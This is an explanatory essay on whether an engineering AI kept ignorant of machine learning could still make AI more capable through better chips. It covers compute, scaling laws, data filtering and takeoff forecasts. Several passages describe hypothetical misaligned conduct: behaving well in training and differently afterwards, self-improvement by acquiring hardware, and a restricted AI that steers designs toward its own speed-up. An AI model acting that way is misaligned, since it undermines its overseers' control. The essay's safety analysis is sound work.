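# Chip and hardware research as an indirect route to more capable AI

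## How better chips make AI more capable

Better hardware can make artificial intelligence (AI) more capable even when nobody changes how AI models work. Developers train and run their models on accelerators, which are chips built mainly for the arithmetic of AI models, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). A faster, cheaper or more energy-efficient accelerator gives every developer who can buy it more computation for the same money, and developers have long used extra computation to make better models. AI systems now help design these chips. This creates a feedback loop, called the chip technology loop, in which AI improves chip designs and manufacturing processes, and the better chips make AI more capable.

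The loop complicates one idea for making AI safer, which is to build domain-restricted AI. Developers train such a system on a limited field, such as physics or engineering, or allow it to work only in that field, and deliberately leave out other knowledge. They might leave out machine learning knowledge, meaning knowledge of how people design, train and run AI models. A system without it might still be able to make AI more capable through hardware, because it could know a great deal about transistors, heat and light, even though it would seem poorly equipped to improve itself or build a successor.

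### Compute as a product

Compute is the amount of calculation available for training or running AI models. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts the operations needed to train the final version of a model. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give a way to estimate that count from the hardware:

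C = n × p × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, p the peak number of operations per second on each chip, u the share of that peak that the chips reach in practice, and t the running time in seconds. In practice u is well below one, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI puts u at around 30–50% for large training runs.

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a developer runs 100,000 accelerators for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% of it, so together they perform about 3.46 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If engineers find a circuit layout that makes each chip 10% faster, the total rises 10%, to 3.80 × 10²⁶. The developer would get the same gain from 10,000 extra chips, ten extra days, or better wiring between chips that let them run at 44% of peak speed instead of 40%.

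The full 10% gain occurs only if the other factors stay the same. If the arithmetic units speed up and the memory does not, the chips spend more time waiting for data and u falls. This is a particular problem in inference (running a finished model), where moving data often takes longer than calculating with it. An index listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026 therefore compares inference chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as operations per second.

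Developers rarely choose n freely. Money limits it, and so does electricity, and the product looks different under each limit:

C = dollars × operations per dollar

C = joules × operations per joule

With a fixed budget, a 10% cut in the price of a chip buys 11% more chips. With a fixed power supply, the total computation depends on the chip's efficiency instead of its price. If each accelerator in the example draws 1,000 watts, cooling included, the site needs 100 megawatts. Over 100 days it uses 8.64 × 10¹⁴ joules, and at 4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule that gives the same 3.46 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that does 10% more work per joule adds 10% to the total without needing more power. It adds much less for a developer who has electricity to spare and no money left, so the value of a hardware advance depends on whether money or power is the tighter limit. An older forecast by Epoch AI estimated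 that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, compared with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

Epoch AI estimated yearly trends for the training runs with the most compute, using data that begin in 2018. Each year, speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of runs by 1.53. Utilisation grew by a factor of perhaps 1.1, though only 22 models had figures for it. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, speed per chip accounts for a little over a quarter of the growth from the three main factors, and the rest came from spending on more chips and training for longer. This share somewhat understates the contribution of hardware research, because cheaper and more efficient chips also helped developers install so many.

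### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how predictions are scored with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of one half gives a score of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, which is worse. The average score over all the tokens in a test text is the loss, or prediction error.

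Between 2020 and 2022 two teams found that loss falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve as compute grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For developers who choose the model size well and have enough text, they fitted

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

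where L is the loss and C₀ a constant. The exponent is small. Doubling compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten lowers it by 11%. The shape of the network (many thin layers or a few wide ones) made only a few per cent of difference over a wide range.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and separated the loss into three parts:

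L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. The term with N is the error added by the model's finite size, and the term with D is the error added by training on a finite amount of data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with more compute can raise N, D or both.

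The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is almost constant because the exponents α and β are nearly equal. Besiroglu and colleagues put this ratio at around 20.

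With these constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their result. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If a hardware gain raises compute by 10% and the increase is divided evenly between N and D, the loss drops to 1.971. That removes only 1.7% of the error that scale can remove, whereas a hundredfold increase in compute removes 56%. One good chip improvement therefore does little by itself, and hardware matters because the improvements multiply. At 1.41 times a year, speed per chip grows about 31-fold in a decade.

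In these formulas, N, D and C are plain counts. An operation adds the same amount to C whether the chip was designed by a human team or by an AI system that had never encountered a description of a neural network. The idea that hardware might get around a restriction on machine learning knowledge rests entirely on this.

Machine learning knowledge affects how efficiently developers use compute. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was four times smaller and trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests without needing better chips. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A system without machine learning knowledge could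 increase the amount of compute but not the efficiency of the algorithms.

The curves look neat, but how far they hold is uncertain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and found that its predictions for larger runs became less accurate as the gap in compute widened. The most recent public data also depart from a slow, steady decline. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that tracking loss is key to understanding progress in AI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from this record that loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. The record gives dates but not the compute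 each model used, so it doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from hardware. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes a very large part of the speed-up in AI research to more efficient use of compute rather than to more compute.

Loss also captures only part of capability. It measures pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the later training that teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared freely downloadable reasoning models that had the same pretraining loss. Their scores on a general capability index still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall (52%, with a range of 35–75%). *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), also found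 that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened. It attributes this to models reasoning at length before they answer and to developers training models on text that other models wrote. Both practices use a lot of compute, so developers still need accelerators as much as before.

### From architecture to data centre

An AI chip goes through many steps before it adds to the compute product. Engineers design and check chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software. They judge a circuit by its power, performance and area (PPA). Performance affects operations per second, and power affects operations per joule. Area affects cost, because a factory can cut more small chips than large ones from each disc of silicon.

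1. Architects decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory, and how data will move between them. They do this with a workload in mind, the set of calculations they expect the chip to run, which makes architecture the step closest to machine learning knowledge. AI could search the possible combinations and predict the speed of each.

2. Engineers turn the architecture into register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which says what a circuit computes and stores on each clock cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChipBench*, a test of how well AI agents design accelerators for language models, used reference designs of 6,843 to 31,884 lines. AI could write and revise this code.

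3. Verification is the search for mistakes in the RTL code, which nobody can easily repair once they are in silicon. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit that saves a result twice whenever the next part of the chip is busy. Its current output is correct, and the error surfaces only several steps later. When they retested 69 designs by AI agents that had already passed their acceptance tests, 45 failed on new inputs or conditions. AI could write harder tests and trace faults to their origin, though on that evidence it also produces faults that ordinary tests miss.

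4. In synthesis, EDA software translates the RTL code into a netlist, the list of the chip's components and the connections between them. AI could find smaller or faster circuits that compute the same thing.

5. Placement and routing give every component in the netlist a position on the chip and draw the wires between them. Long wires cost time and energy. AI could propose layouts that shorten them.

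6. Tape-out is the moment the company sends the finished design to the factory. A mistake that slips through can cost a new set of masks, the patterned plates used in manufacture, and months of delay. AI could help with the final checks against the factory's rules.

7. In lithography, the factory projects the pattern on each mask onto a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating, then etches the pattern or deposits new material, and repeats this layer by layer. The features are so small that light blurs them. AI could calculate mask shapes that compensate for the blur.

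8. Packaging joins the finished chips to memory and to the connections that carry power and data. In its older forecast Epoch AI named advanced packaging as one of the constraints on the supply of AI chips, so progress here could raise n even if no chip became faster. AI could simulate heat and mechanical stress in new designs and suggest better materials.

9. In the data centre, operators link thousands of accelerators, supply them with electricity and carry off the heat. AI could adjust the cooling, which frees power for more chips, and schedule the work so that fewer of them stand idle.

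## The view that leaving out machine learning makes an engineering AI safer

People who favour domain-restricted AI argue that a system is less dangerous if it knows nothing about the subjects it would need to understand to cause harm. An engineering AI could write RTL code or improve a cooling system without reading about politics, psychology or neural networks. The researchers who developed this idea worried mainly about AI systems knowing about people. Leaving out machine learning applies the same method to a different subject, so the claim that it also makes a system safer needs a separate argument.

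### Proposals to restrict what an AI knows

The best-known proposal is STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a model that developers train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools to examine the model's internal computations and check that it isn't reasoning about anything outside those subjects. A model without detailed information about human behaviour would be much less able to trick the people in charge of it.

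Hubinger assessed the proposal on four points, two about safety and two about whether anyone would want to build it. The first safety point, outer alignment, is whether people would like a model that pursued its training objective perfectly. Hubinger thought STEM AI would probably fail here, because the best possible problem-solver might adopt goals that help with almost any task and that bring it into conflict with humans. The proposal therefore depends on inner alignment, which is whether training produces a model that actually pursues the intended objective. The sandbox helps but isn't enough, because a model that considers only things inside the sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. Hubinger thought developers could try to stop the model from developing any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or could make sure that any such search evaluates answers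 by a fixed standard and ignores their consequences. Either might be easier in a model that doesn't represent people, because modelling agents may make a system more like an agent itself.

A system is training competitive if a leading developer could train it without losing its lead. Hubinger left this question open in 2020 because the answer depends on how well machine learning handles scientific problems compared with language. A system is performance competitive if, once finished, it would do what people want from advanced AI. A system confined to science can't do most jobs, though Hubinger noted that one able to solve problems such as protein folding could bring larger economic gains than any other kind of AI.

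Hubinger also warned that STEM AI couldn't help researchers align other AI systems, because its own safety comes from not thinking about humans. The technology it invented might therefore make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be safe. Hubinger named no particular technology, but better chips would fit the description.

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give the fullest reasons for keeping knowledge of people out of an AI system. They imagine an AI that designs a transit network for a new city and whose plans look good to the people who check them. If the AI has a detailed model of human judgement, the plans may look good only because it has learned what people approve of. If it has no such model, the checkers' approval is better evidence that the plans are good. They compare this to an exam, where a high score means less if the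 student studied past papers instead of the subject. They also expect software bugs to do more damage in a system that understands people, since such a system is already close to one that manipulates them.

Proponents of this view concede that the approach is difficult. It isn't obvious how to get useful work from a system that doesn't know what people want, and even abstract tasks reveal something about whoever set them. Chip design partly avoids the first problem, because engineers can set numerical targets for power, performance and area.

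The most detailed method is older. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumes a hard case in which AI systems can already build better AI systems and nobody can tell what they know by looking inside them. Drexler would direct this ability at a different goal, making the smallest program that can still learn almost anything:

Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

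The first "initial-AI" does the rewriting and the second is the system it rewrites. MDL stands for minimum description length, so a shorter program scores better, provided it still passes a set of learning tests. Facts take up space, so the shortest program would leave out nearly everything that someone could teach it later, such as vocabulary.

Developers would then teach each copy of this almost empty learner one speciality, using material they had checked. Drexler calls this control over incoming information "knowledge metering". One of his examples of a specialist is a superintelligent computer architect. A second round of distillation could remove the specialist's ability to learn. Developers could also restart it from the same saved state before every task, so it never accumulates knowledge from its work. For engineering, Drexler sketches a team of specialists. One discusses requirements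 with the user, another turns them into a physical specification, and others generate and test designs without dealing with the user.

Metering works best on facts that can't be deduced. However intelligent a system is, it can't work out Chinese vocabulary without seeing some Chinese. Drexler admits that for informal knowledge of the world, how much a system might infer could be "extraordinarily hard to judge". He also accepts that safe specialists could be dangerous in combination, and that the reasoning behind circuit design lies on a continuum with strategic planning.

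None of these authors excludes knowledge of AI. Hubinger, Kumar and Garrabrant exclude knowledge of humans. A STEM AI could in principle study neural networks as mathematics. Drexler excludes whatever a specialist doesn't need for its work, so a developer could use his method to withhold machine learning, but he doesn't propose this. The learner he starts from must be able to improve AI systems, and he expects it to keep some knowledge from the formal sciences, which he says include computer science and statistics.

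### From ignorance of training to inability to self-improve

The argument for leaving out machine learning can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. To improve itself deliberately, or to build a better successor, an AI system must choose a change to the way a model works or learns, and must have some reason to expect that the change will help.
2. Choosing such changes well takes machine learning knowledge.
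3. A domain-restricted AI lacks this knowledge and has no way to get it.
4. It therefore can't deliberately improve itself or build a better successor.

Much of machine learning consists of facts that can only be found by experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, had to find the best ratio of training tokens to parameters this way. A system trained without this material would have to repeat such experiments, and its operators would probably notice if a circuit-design tool started requesting thousands of accelerators. The system would also lack information about what training is and how it works, which should make it harder for it to behave well during training and differently afterwards.

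The claim that the system cannot get the knowledge is weaker, because ordinary engineering can easily lead to the basic method of machine learning. Suppose simulating one version of a circuit takes an hour. A designer who wants to compare a million versions might simulate a few thousand and fit a formula that predicts the results for the rest. If the formula has many adjustable numbers, and the designer tunes them step by step to reduce the error, the result is much like a small neural network. An AI engineer that knows calculus and statistics could do the same, and this is one way it might create the other models that worried Hubinger. It would still be far from knowing how to train a leading language model.

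Leaving out machine learning might stop an engineering AI from redesigning itself alone, but it wouldn't stop an AI company from using the system's inventions, including better chips. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces the idea of recursive improvement to I. J. Good's 1965 discussion of machines that help design more capable successors, and points out that such improvement doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself. The process can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

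A defender of the restriction can accept all this and still argue that if people have to carry each result from the engineering system to an AI developer, they can examine it and refuse. That is weaker protection than a system that cannot contribute to better AI at all, and it depends on people recognising what a result could do.

### Can developers leave a subject out?

A practical objection is that no capable system of this kind exists. There are narrow scientific systems, such as those that predict how proteins fold, but the leading models that can handle a wide range of engineering tasks were trained on most of the public internet, including research papers, textbooks and code about machine learning. If that breadth is what makes them good at engineering, a restricted model might be safe mainly because it was weak.

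Removing a subject from a model after training is difficult. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the demanding standard that restoring the lost ability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Researchers dispute whether existing "unlearning" methods truly remove knowledge. The paper describes filtering the data before training as the most intuitive alternative.

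The best evidence that filtering can work comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to test whether filtering could keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. The classifier needed less than 1% of the compute used for training.

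The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed material when the questions came without a list of possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models withstood this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after the initial training.

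This shows that a language model can lack knowledge of a scientific subject and remain otherwise normal, at least at a small scale. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides some evidence that the approach could work in larger models. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Filtering became more effective as model size increased over two orders of magnitude. For the largest model, it slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in compute.

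No published experiment seems to do the same for machine learning knowledge. The closest is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tested whether discussion of AI in the training text affects how a model behaves. Its keyword filter flagged 9.30% of the documents in the main training data and 7.88% in a later stage, and the researchers replaced them with other text. The resulting models performed about as well as the others on capability tests. This suggests developers can cut a lot of writing about AI without ruining a model. But the filter was meant to catch references to AI systems, especially negative ones, so a lecture on optimisation that never mentioned AI might have passed through it. The test scores also don't show whether the models became worse at machine learning.

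Machine learning may also be harder to remove than dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Recipes for training large language models probably fit the first description, but linear algebra, statistics and programming appear all over science, and an engineering AI needs them. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) identifies a basic limit on unlearning, which is that a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a dangerous ability. Filtering has the same limit if developers have to leave those pieces in the training data.

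Putting machine learning back would also be cheaper than putting biology back. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much training, and they expect that an attacker would mainly struggle to find good data. The set of biology texts and tests they used, together with its companion sets, cost more than $200,000 to create. Anyone who wanted to teach machine learning to an engineering AI trained without it could download textbooks, papers and working code for free.

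The engineer might not even need retraining to use machine learning. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions based on the summaries of 1,000 biology papers, and they gave their own models each summary along with its question. The filtered models answered well, despite never having learned the subject. A restricted engineer with a search tool could look up machine learning, so its developers would have to control what it reads both in training and at work. Drexler's metering covers both, but it is awkward to apply when the task is designing an AI chip, because the description of the workload may explain part of how a neural network operates.

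## The view that better hardware gets around the restriction

Suppose developers solve every problem with filtering and build an engineering AI that knows nothing about machine learning and never finds out. It could still design a better chip. On the opposing view, that is enough to defeat the restriction, because AI companies will buy the chip and train stronger models on it. No published author seems to make this whole argument about domain-restricted AI. The version below combines claims that several people have made separately, mostly about AI in general:

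1. AI systems become more capable when their developers have more compute.
2. Research on chips, materials and energy increases compute, and AI systems can do part of that research.
3. They can do it without machine learning knowledge.
4. The results reach people who develop AI.
5. An AI system without machine learning knowledge can therefore still make AI more capable.

The conclusion is modest. It doesn't say how much more capable AI would become, how soon, or which AI systems would benefit.

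Few people dispute premise 1, which rests on the scaling laws. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a model of AI progress in which capability depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Most technical disagreement concerns premise 2. Human engineers have clearly raised compute, but researchers disagree about how much AI systems have added. They argue, for example, about whether reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) lays out chips better than older software. The evidence is also uneven across chip design by language-model agents; research on materials, wiring and lithography; and data-centre power and cooling. Premise 3 depends on how much a chip designer must know about the workload. Premise 4 depends on whether anyone can recognise and withhold a result that would add compute, and on whether export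 controls cover such results.

Some critics could accept all four premises and reply that hardware gains arrive slowly and visibly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, argues that limits on how fast physical work such as chip manufacturing can go will dampen self-improvement. People also disagree about whether the gains would compound, with each generation of AI improving the next generation of chips. The argument above doesn't depend on compounding, since a single better chip would be enough.

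### Where the parts come from

The oldest part of this view is the idea that machines could design better machines. In a lecture at IBM, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1959) imagined a machine costing $100 million that people could use to design an even better one. Good (1965) gave the famous version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that it must, because there may be no explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, or if some other input runs short.

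A domain-restricted AI isn't ultraintelligent in Good's sense, because it doesn't surpass people at everything. But Good's inference that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines relies only on its ability to design machines. In 1965 that ability would have included much of what is now machine learning. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast network of artificial neurons, and suggested giving many of them a tiny radio transmitter and receiver each. The strength of a connection would depend on how accurately two neurons were tuned to each other, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning. An engineer could hardly have designed that hardware without knowing how the machine learned.

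In modern AI, one group of people usually designs chips that multiply large tables of numbers quickly, and another group writes the learning method as software that runs on them. This division of labour makes Premise 3 plausible.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill at the Oxford research institute Forethought, similarly divides feedback loops into three. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and everything else that doesn't involve hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (accelerator design), TSMC (manufacturing) and ASML (lithography machines), so that existing factories could produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

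Forethought argues that chip technology could drive rapid progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so, and thinks the chip loop is more likely than not to accelerate by itself once AI has automated it. These claims are not about restricted systems, but if the loops are separate, leaving out machine learning keeps a system out of the software loop and has little effect on its work in the chip loop.

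Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than software, partly because chip research relies on specialised knowledge that passes from master to apprentice among people who don't work at AI companies. This supports premise 3 and weakens premise 2. It suggests that chip researchers already do much of their work without the knowledge that AI companies have, but it also means that a restricted AI would have trouble learning the work, because little of the specialised knowledge is available as training data.

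*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) makes a much stronger claim for hardware. It concludes that the barriers to self-improvement through better algorithms are too high for an intelligence explosion, and that a system trying to improve its predictions would first need faster hardware and better data. If so, a restriction on machine learning would block the less important route. The claim looks weaker now. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. The figure shows how much there was to gain from algorithms, though it doesn't show that an AI could have made those gains alone, since people did much of the work.

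At Google, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini created AlphaChip, a program that decides where to put a chip's components. The company they later founded, Ricursive Intelligence (2025), announced at its launch in December that it aimed to close the self-improvement loop between AI and the chips that run it. The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI on its own* (2026) reported in January that the company had raised $335 million.

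The founders explain their reasoning in *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview that is partly promotion because its publisher, Sequoia Capital, is an investor in the company. Goldie argues that neural networks existed for decades but weren't very effective until computers became powerful enough, and that more compute still produces more intelligence. Mirhoseini adds that faster chip design would bring the next generation of AI sooner, and that this AI could then help design the next chips.

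Their interview also supports premise 4. They expect their first customers to be chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek, followed by any company with a large enough workload to justify its own chip. AI developers would get the designs by buying them, so nobody would have to steal or leak one.

The founders' evidence on premise 3 points both ways. Goldie notes that engineers designed GPUs for graphics, and that people later used them for neural networks because they were good at multiplying large matrices. Work on graphics therefore made AI more capable. Google's chip designers judged AlphaChip's layouts by wire length, congestion, timing, power and area, which an engineer can understand without knowing about neural networks. However, Mirhoseini sees co-design, in which people adapt models and chips to each other, as the path to greater efficiency, and co-design requires somebody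 who understands the models. Ricursive's own platform is also not domain-restricted, since it runs on a language model that the company describes in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview*.

### Who benefits from the better chips

A restricted system that helps design better chips could make AI more capable in two ways, which people often confuse. Its developers could retrain it on those chips, or outsiders could use the chips to train other systems that have no restriction.

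Retraining would make the restricted system a better engineer, and it might then design still better chips. Its developers wouldn't have to give it any machine learning knowledge, because they could use the same method as before on a larger scale. They might not have to retrain it at all. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that doubling the compute for running models lets a company run twice as many. The operators of an engineering AI could run more copies, or let each copy test more designs.

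But the restriction would limit what retraining could achieve, because the developers would have less text to train on. The scaling formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, with the corrected constants, gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the restricted system is the size of Chinchilla, and its developers have already used all 1.4 trillion tokens of suitable text. Better chips then give them 100 times as much compute. They can make the model larger but have no new text to train it on, so they remove 42% of the error that scale can remove, compared with 56% if they could also add text. Even an infinitely large model would remove only 52%. Developers could loosen this limit by repeating text or by training the system on new problems in a circuit simulator. A more capable system might also infer more of what its developers had left out, so retraining could gradually weaken the restriction.

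Outsiders don't have this problem. They can train on any text they like, employ machine learning researchers, and already have the efficient algorithms. By Cunningham and colleagues' measure, a developer in 2026 gets as much from one operation as a developer in 2019 got from 700. The restricted system therefore only has to help supply the compute.

For this to happen, the restricted system doesn't need to intend to improve AI, know anything about itself, or even know that AI exists. Suppose its operators ask for a memory circuit that uses less power, and it produces one. A chip company licenses the circuit and puts it in an accelerator, and an AI company buys 100,000 of them. Every step from the circuit to a more capable model happens outside the restricted system. A safety test for deception or a desire for power in that system could correctly find neither.

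Ordinary software has contributed to AI in the same way. Drexler's *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes how machine learning researchers once worked out by hand the calculus for adjusting a network's parameters. Theano, a programming tool, automated that work without having goals or any knowledge of AI. Together with large datasets and GPUs, such tools helped set off the rapid growth of neural networks. Drexler sees recursive improvement generally as many specialised tools speeding up research, and a restricted engineer could easily be one of them.

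A loop could then continue without the restricted system. Outsiders could train a stronger model on the new chips, one that knew about both chips and machine learning, and then ask it to design the next chips. The restricted system might stay as safe as its developers intended while AI as a whole became more dangerous. People who think any further progress towards powerful AI is dangerous would find little comfort in the restricted system's good behaviour. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for stopping such progress, calls better algorithms "just as deadly as better hardware".

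### What the restriction could still prevent

None of this shows that a restricted system could redesign itself, rather than help people build better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Better circuits alone wouldn't let a restricted system do this, and the system would have little knowledge of how to make a successor share its goals.

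*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives some support to this distinction. It argues that improving one component doesn't necessarily improve a system's general research ability, and that anyone who describes self-improvement as autonomous should specify how much people are involved and when. For now, people are involved at every step of the hardware route, so the restriction could prevent a system from improving itself secretly even though it couldn't prevent the system from contributing to AI progress.

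The restriction offers less protection against a system that is trying only to run faster. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will increase its expected reward. Such a program might prove that it should spend ten years building faster hardware. Good made a similar point in 1965: a machine that refused to design its own replacement, to avoid losing its job, could still improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment".

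A restricted engineer could reason this way with very little knowledge of AI. It would know that programs run faster on faster processors. If it also learned that it was a program, and had goals that more speed would serve, it might favour designs that its owners were likely to install in their own data centre. This would be a deliberate but limited attempt at self-improvement. Leaving out machine learning wouldn't be enough to prevent it, and developers would also have to keep the system from learning about its own situation or make sure it had no such goals.

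Developers could also extend the restriction to hardware. Anthropic appears to have done something similar with Claude Fable 5. It announced safeguards that make the model less effective at some AI development work without telling the user, and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The software developer Simon Willison objected to a model that silently gives worse answers to questions about "ML accelerator design". The safeguards limit the model's help without removing its knowledge, but by Willison's account Anthropic is treating chip design and machine learning as parts of the same problem. A developer who applied that rule to an engineering AI would give up some of the AI's most valuable work, and would still have to decide what to do about memory, cooling and power supplies, which are useful for AI and for almost every other kind of computing.

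## The view that hardware gains come slowly and in plain sight

Some people accept that an engineering AI could make AI more capable through better chips, but doubt that this is the most worrying route. A new design adds no compute until a factory has made the chips and people have installed them, whereas a company can try a better training method at once on the chips it already owns. On this view, hardware gains arrive late, depend on a handful of companies, and require expensive chips that inspectors can count, so governments and companies would have time to react.

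### AI 2027 and its authors' later views

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research at a leading company and becomes superintelligent within about a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with several supplements. One supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), starts by assuming that a "superhuman coder" appears in March 2027. This is an AI that does the work of an AI company's best programmer faster and more cheaply. The forecast's median date for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, is April 2028.

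The forecasters explain in one sentence why they concentrated on software. Developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train better AI, whereas a better hardware design takes a long time to produce at scale, at least "using anything like our current methods". They therefore left hardware out by holding training compute fixed, so the forecast is no evidence that hardware would add little.

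Their reason holds only if everything else happens fast. If superintelligence follows the superhuman coder within a year, few of the chips that AI designs in the meantime will be ready, but those chips could matter a great deal if it takes five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland were very unsure which to expect, and their 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

In December 2025 they and two colleagues replaced the forecast with a new model, which they describe in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model includes growth in compute but still leaves out AI's own contribution to hardware research and production. A very fast software explosion is less likely in this model than in the earlier forecast. In some simulations progress fizzles out, and AI reaches superintelligence only after developers obtain more compute.

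Lifland adjusted the results by hand to allow for what the model omits. Lifland writes that hardware has longer lead times than software, but that a year might be enough for hardware to make a substantial difference. Lifland raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding only from 26% to 30%, but raised the chance of reaching it within three years from 43% to 60%. Automated work on hardware and in the wider economy was a main reason for the larger increase.

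By the time of a 2026 interview with the podcast AXRP, Lifland's median for the same step was two years, with about a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten. Lifland considered the slower cases less pressing "because we can do stuff about them later". The argument for worrying less about hardware depends almost entirely on this reasoning, which assumes that somebody will use the extra time.

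### From a new circuit to a working cluster

If an engineering AI finds an arithmetic circuit that uses less power, the circuit has to go through several stages before it helps anyone train or run a model. Recent dates for most of these stages come from Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom to run finished models.

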